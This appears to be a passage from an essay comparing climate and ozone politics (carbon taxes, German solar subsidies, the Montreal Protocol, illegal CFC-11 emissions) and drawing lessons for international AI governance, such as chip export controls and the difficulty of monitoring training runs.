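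The UN assessment concludes that the world will now exceed 1.5°C of warming. Returning to that level by 2100 with as little overshoot as possible would require cutting emissions by 45% by 2035, but current pledges would cut them by 11% to 15% if governments kept them in full. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports that present policies lead to about 2.8°C of warming by 2100 and the pledges to 2.6°C.

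The United States, the second-largest emitter, left the Paris Agreement for the second time on 27 January 2026, according to News' *US exit from Paris climate agreement takes effect* (2026). In November, governments at the annual UN climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, could not agree on an overall statement. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, the United Kingdom and several vulnerable countries rejected a text with no clear reference to curbing fossil fuels. In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) blame the EU for the failure because it threatened to walk out over a text that many developing countries were ready to accept.

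The conference decides by consensus. European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) explains that a small group of countries could therefore block any mention of fossil fuels, and a larger group could then block a text that didn't mention them.

Emissions growth has slowed from 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8% a year since 2016. Researchers expect carbon dioxide from fossil fuels to fall by 0.4% in 2026, the first drop since 2020 (Gulf News, *Fossil fuel emissions fall due to Iran war, renewables*, 2026). However, the margin of error runs from a 1.5% fall to a 0.6% rise, and the study's lead researcher attributes about half of the expected fall to the war in Iran, which made oil expensive (We Demain, *Émissions de CO₂*, 2026). Emissions also dipped in 1974, 1981, 1992, 1998 and 2009, but rose again each time (Financial Express, *Global CO2 emissions to drop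 0.4% this year*, 2026).

### Support that falls when a price is attached

In a 2019 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of Americans wanted "aggressive" action on climate change, but only about a third would pay an extra $100 a year in tax for it. Voters in Washington State have faced this choice in actual elections.

In 2016 they rejected a carbon tax by 59% to 41%. It would have started at $15 a tonne and returned the money through other tax cuts. Some environmental groups opposed it because they wanted the state to spend the revenue on clean energy and poorer communities. In 2018 campaigners proposed a fee that did so, also starting at $15, and it lost by about 57% to 43%. Burning a gallon of petrol releases about 8.9 kilograms of carbon dioxide, so for a driver who uses 500 gallons a year, the fee would have come to:

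500 × 0.0089 tonnes × $15 ≈ $67

Heating and electricity would have added to this cost. But 1% of a $70,000 household income is $700, so voters rejected a fee that would have cost them much less than the contribution in the worldwide survey. Oil companies paid for most of the campaign against the fee. That campaign spent about $31 million, roughly twice as much as the fee's supporters spent.

In 2021 the state's legislature then put a price on carbon without a referendum, passing a law that makes large polluters buy permits. After fuel prices rose, opponents forced a repeal vote in November 2024, but 62% of voters chose to keep the law. By then, revenue from the permits was funding public transport and other projects. A carbon price seems easier to defend than to introduce, which fits Gilens and Page's finding that the status quo has an advantage.

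The French government had less success. It planned to raise the tax on diesel by about 6.5 cents a litre in January 2019, which would have cost someone who drove a long way to work and used 1,500 litres a year nearly 100 euros. On 17 November 2018 more than a quarter of a million people in yellow safety vests blocked roads across the country, and after three weeks of protests the government cancelled the increase. Besides the price of fuel, the protesters were angry that the government had recently abolished most of the tax on wealth. Many people thought it was asking drivers to pay for a cut that had gone to the rich.

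Returning the revenue from a carbon tax to the public doesn't necessarily win people over. For *Yellow Vests, Pessimistic Beliefs, and Carbon Tax Aversion* (2022), Thomas Douenne and Adrien Fabre asked about 3,000 French people about a carbon tax that would return its revenue to all adults in equal shares. Most rejected it. They tended to overestimate what they would lose and doubted that the tax would reduce pollution. Some of the opposition to paying for climate policy is therefore distrust of the people who design it.

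### Lobbies and free riders

Climate policy imposes large losses on a few companies and gives everyone a small benefit. Olson expected small groups to organise better than large ones in this situation. The sociologist Robert Brulle counted about $2 billion spent on lobbying the US Congress about climate change between 2000 and 2016. Fossil fuel companies, electric utilities and transport companies spent roughly ten times as much as environmental groups and the renewable energy industry.

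In *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy* (2019), Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode estimated how lobbying affected a bill to cap American emissions that passed the House of Representatives in 2009 and died in the Senate. They compared companies' share prices with betting odds on whether such a cap would become law, which showed which companies investors expected to gain or lose. They then looked at how much each company had lobbied. They estimated that lobbying cut the bill's chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points, because the companies that expected to lose lobbied more effectively than those that expected to gain.

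Governments also have a reason to leave the work to one another. Suppose that a tonne of carbon dioxide does D dollars of damage worldwide, that a country suffers a share s of the damage, and that cutting a tonne costs it c dollars. A government that considers only its own country will make the cut if:

s × D > c

If D is $200, a country that suffers 1% of the damage gains $2 from each tonne it cuts. It will therefore refuse to cut a tonne at a cost of $10, although the world would gain $190 overall.

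Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger doubt that free riding explains much. In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), they argue that governments have usually adopted or dropped climate policies because of who was winning domestic political fights, with little regard to what other countries did. The Paris Agreement supports them in one respect. The Independent's *Trump officially pulls US out of landmark Paris climate agreement for second time* points out that no other country has followed the United States out. But staying in requires little, because each member chooses its own target. Free riding could be keeping the pledges small even if it doesn't drive anyone out.

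### Whether climate policy follows opinion

Schaffer, Oehl and Bernauer (2021) tested whether public opinion affects climate policy despite these obstacles. *Are policymakers responsive to public demand in climate politics?* covers the United States, Canada, Germany, Switzerland, Italy and Spain between 1995 and 2010. Pollsters had not asked the same questions in all six countries over those years, so the researchers coded newspaper articles instead. They measured how much attention climate change received separately from what people wanted done about it, and compared both with the number of climate policies each country adopted in a year.

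Governments adopted more policies when opinion moved towards action. Attention alone mattered less, and its effect was strongest when opinion also favoured action. The pattern held when the researchers matched demands about a particular subject, such as wind power, with policies on that subject.

This is better evidence for the third premise than most of the American research, but it has two weaknesses. Newspapers quote organised groups more often than ordinary people, so the measure may partly reflect what campaigners wanted. Counting policies also gives a refrigerator label the same weight as a coal tax. A government could respond to the public every year with many popular measures that are too weak to reduce emissions much.

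### How solar power became cheap

The policies that eventually made the most difference were ones that looked wasteful at first. A solar panel costs less the more of them the industry has made, because manufacturers learn to use less material and waste less of it. Since the 1970s the price has fallen by about a fifth each time the total number of panels ever made has doubled:

price after d doublings = starting price × 0.8ᵈ

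Ten doublings therefore reduce the price to about 11% of its original level. The cost figures in the table come from the International Renewable Energy Agency.

| | 2010 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity from a new large solar plant, per kilowatt-hour | 41.7 cents | 4.3 cents |
| Large battery storage, per kilowatt-hour of capacity | $2,571 | $192 |
| Solar capacity added worldwide in the year | About 17 gigawatts | About 600 gigawatts |
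| Solar share of the world's electricity | About 0.2% | About 7% |

This changed what it costs a country to hold back from burning coal. Suppose that coal power costs 7 cents per kilowatt-hour and releases a kilogram of carbon dioxide. Replacing 1,000 kilowatt-hours then avoids one tonne:

2010: 1,000 × ($0.417 − $0.07) = $347 per tonne

2024: 1,000 × ($0.043 − $0.07) = −$27 per tonne

By 2024 a government could make the emissions cut and save money, so the condition s × D > c held even for a country that cared nothing about the climate. Batteries reduce the problem of supplying solar power at night. If a battery lasts for 5,000 charges, storing a kilowatt-hour costs about 4 cents, compared with 51 cents in 2010. These figures exclude interest and lost energy, and batteries don't help with a dark northern winter.

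Public support did much to bring down the price of solar panels. The United States paid for much of the early research, and Japan subsidised panels on homes in the 1990s, but Germany created the first really large market. Campaigners in the city of Aachen, where many people wanted an alternative to nuclear power after Chernobyl, persuaded the council to make the local utility pay owners of solar panels enough to cover their costs. Other towns copied the scheme. In 2000 two members of parliament, Hans-Josef Fell and Hermann Scheer, helped write it into national law. Anyone with solar panels could sell electricity to the grid for about 51 cents per kilowatt-hour for 20 years, and all electricity customers shared the cost.

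By 2017 Germany's surcharge for renewable energy had reached 6.88 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about 240 euros a year for a household that used 3,500 kilowatt-hours. That is more than twice what the French increase would have cost the diesel driver, although the surcharge had built up over many years. Yet Germans did not block the roads, and regular surveys for an agency that promotes renewable energy found that more than nine in ten considered the expansion of renewables important. The law spread the cost over everyone and gave a clear profit to those who took part, which reversed the usual pattern of climate policy. By 2012 private citizens and farmers owned nearly half of the country's renewable capacity.

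Counting only the coal it replaced, German solar power cost $347 a tonne, more than the $200 of worldwide damage (D) that each tonne was assumed to cause. Its main benefit was to make later panels cheaper, and most of that benefit went to other countries. By Hirshleifer's reasoning, each country should leave this kind of contribution to others. The best explanation of why Germany went ahead is that its public wanted to do something about energy and a law paid people to do it.

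Other European countries fit the pattern. In *Public opinion and environmental policy output*, Anderson, Böhmelt and Ward (2017) compared Eurobarometer surveys with new renewable energy policies in Europe between 1974 and 2015, using 735 observations that each covered one country in one year. Governments introduced more of these policies when public opinion shifted towards prioritising the environment. The method compares each country with itself over time, so lasting differences between, say, Sweden and Poland can't explain the result. An event that changed both opinion and policy, such as an oil crisis, still could.

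But commitment to the climate was only part of the reason solar power spread. Gregory Nemet shows in *How Solar Energy Became Cheap* (2019) how Chinese companies, with help from their government, built enormous factories to sell panels to Germany and the countries that followed its example. China wanted exports and jobs. Later buyers had even less need to care about the climate. Pakistan imported about 17 gigawatts of panels in 2024, largely because power from its grid was expensive and unreliable.

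Solar power, wind power and electric cars have now grown enough to cancel about two-thirds of the extra emissions that rising energy demand would otherwise have caused in 2026, We Demain reports. The remaining third shows that a cheap substitute lets people stop burning coal but doesn't make them stop. Emissions from coal are still expected to rise by 0.6% this year.

### Spray cans and the Montreal Protocol

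The ozone layer absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into that layer and destroy it. American shoppers reacted before their government did. Cass Sunstein reports in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that they cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. The company S. C. Johnson dropped CFCs from its products in 1975, and the United States banned them from most sprays in 1978.

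This boycott was easy, like the one against modified tomato paste, because people could switch from spray to roll-on deodorant. Few thought about the CFCs in their refrigerators or wall foam. World CFC production fell for some years, then climbed again as those other uses grew. DuPont, the largest producer, stopped most of its research on substitutes around 1980, when further rules looked unlikely.

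In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. By the following year DuPont expected new rules, so it resumed its research and supported an international limit. Two dozen countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 and agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. As substitutes appeared, governments tightened the timetable, and rich countries ended nearly all production by 1996. Every country has since joined. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

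The balance of costs and benefits was far more favourable than for early climate policy. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost the country $21 billion and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if the United States had acted alone, it would have gained well over $1 trillion by this estimate. In the earlier formula, s × D was so much larger than c that the biggest producer had no reason to wait for other countries.

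Smaller countries might still have stayed out and sold CFCs to the rest. The protocol therefore banned its members from trading the chemicals with countries that had not joined, and later from buying products that contained them, such as air conditioners, from those countries. A country that refused to join would have lost its best customers. Rich members also set up a fund to help poorer ones pay for the switch away from CFCs. Public alarm had helped to start the negotiations, but these terms gave even indifferent governments a reason to sign.

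Many companies replaced CFCs with gases that do not deplete ozone but trap a lot of heat, so in 2016 governments amended the Montreal Protocol to phase those gases down too.

### Illegal CFC-11 from eastern China

Production of CFC-11, which factories had used to make insulating foam, was supposed to end in 2010. Its concentration in the air fell steadily until about 2012, then more slowly. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration calculated that somebody must be releasing about 13,000 tonnes a year more than before, probably in East Asia.

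Matthew Rigby and colleagues (2019) used stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase. The air contained more CFC-11 when the wind came from eastern China. They used weather models to trace that air back to its source, and located most of the new emissions in and around Shandong and Hebei provinces. Investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaigning group, had asked foam manufacturers in China whether they used CFC-11. Eighteen companies admitted using it, because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

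The Chinese government inspected factories and prosecuted some of their owners, and by 2019 world emissions had dropped back to roughly their earlier level. The treaty had not changed, and everyone involved probably wanted to protect the ozone layer about as much as before. Scientists had added evidence that somebody was cheating and where, but they didn't publish it until about six years after the extra emissions began.

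### What carries over to AI

DuPont's research programme may hold the most useful lesson for AI. The company looked for substitutes for CFCs when it expected limits on them and stopped when it didn't, so public pressure affected how much its chemists achieved. A law that made developers prove certain safety properties before releasing a model could encourage safety research in the same way, because a company with a better test or more reliable containment could sell its product sooner. Governments could also reward such methods in advance, as Germany did with solar power.

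However, the German subsidy paid for a technology that already worked and only needed to become cheaper. Nobody yet has a method for controlling AI systems much more capable than people. Public money could pay many more people to look for one, but prices can't fall predictably with production until a working method exists.

AI also lacks an obvious substitute. Refrigerators work just as well without CFCs, and solar electricity runs the same appliances as electricity from fossil fuels. A company that wants a more capable model can't buy a safe equivalent, because the ability that makes the model dangerous may also be the one it is paying for. Specialised systems can replace general models for some purposes. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins but can't plan an attack on a computer network. However, frontier developers hope to sell systems that can do most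 kinds of office work, and a collection of narrow tools wouldn't serve those customers as well. Until narrow tools did, restraint in AI would require about as much sacrifice as restraint in energy did before solar power became cheap.

The Montreal Protocol's trade penalties are easier to transfer to AI. A group of countries that included the United States, the Netherlands and Taiwan could refuse to supply advanced chips, or the machines that make them, to any country outside an AI agreement. Those countries would lose something they badly need, as non-members did under the Protocol. The threat would weaken as other countries learned to make their own chips, which China is already trying to do.

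Monitoring would be harder for AI than for CFCs. CFC-11 stays in the air for about half a century and spreads around the world, so scientists in Japan can detect a breach in China without anyone's permission. A training run leaves no such trace outside the data centre.

The harm also builds up differently than it does in AI. Emissions of greenhouse gases and CFCs add up across countries, so partial restraint still reduces the harm. A few dishonest foam factories delayed the recovery of the ozone layer only slightly, and a government that starts cutting its emissions ten years late still prevents some warming. In AI, the protection that restraint provides depends on the least restrained developer.

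Finally, the successes were slow. The Montreal Protocol came 13 years after Molina and Rowland's warning, and rich countries took another nine to stop making CFCs. Solar power could not compete with coal in most places until more than ten years after Germany passed its solar law. If AI policy moved at the pace of the ozone treaties, counting from OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, governments would agree on a first limit in about 2035.
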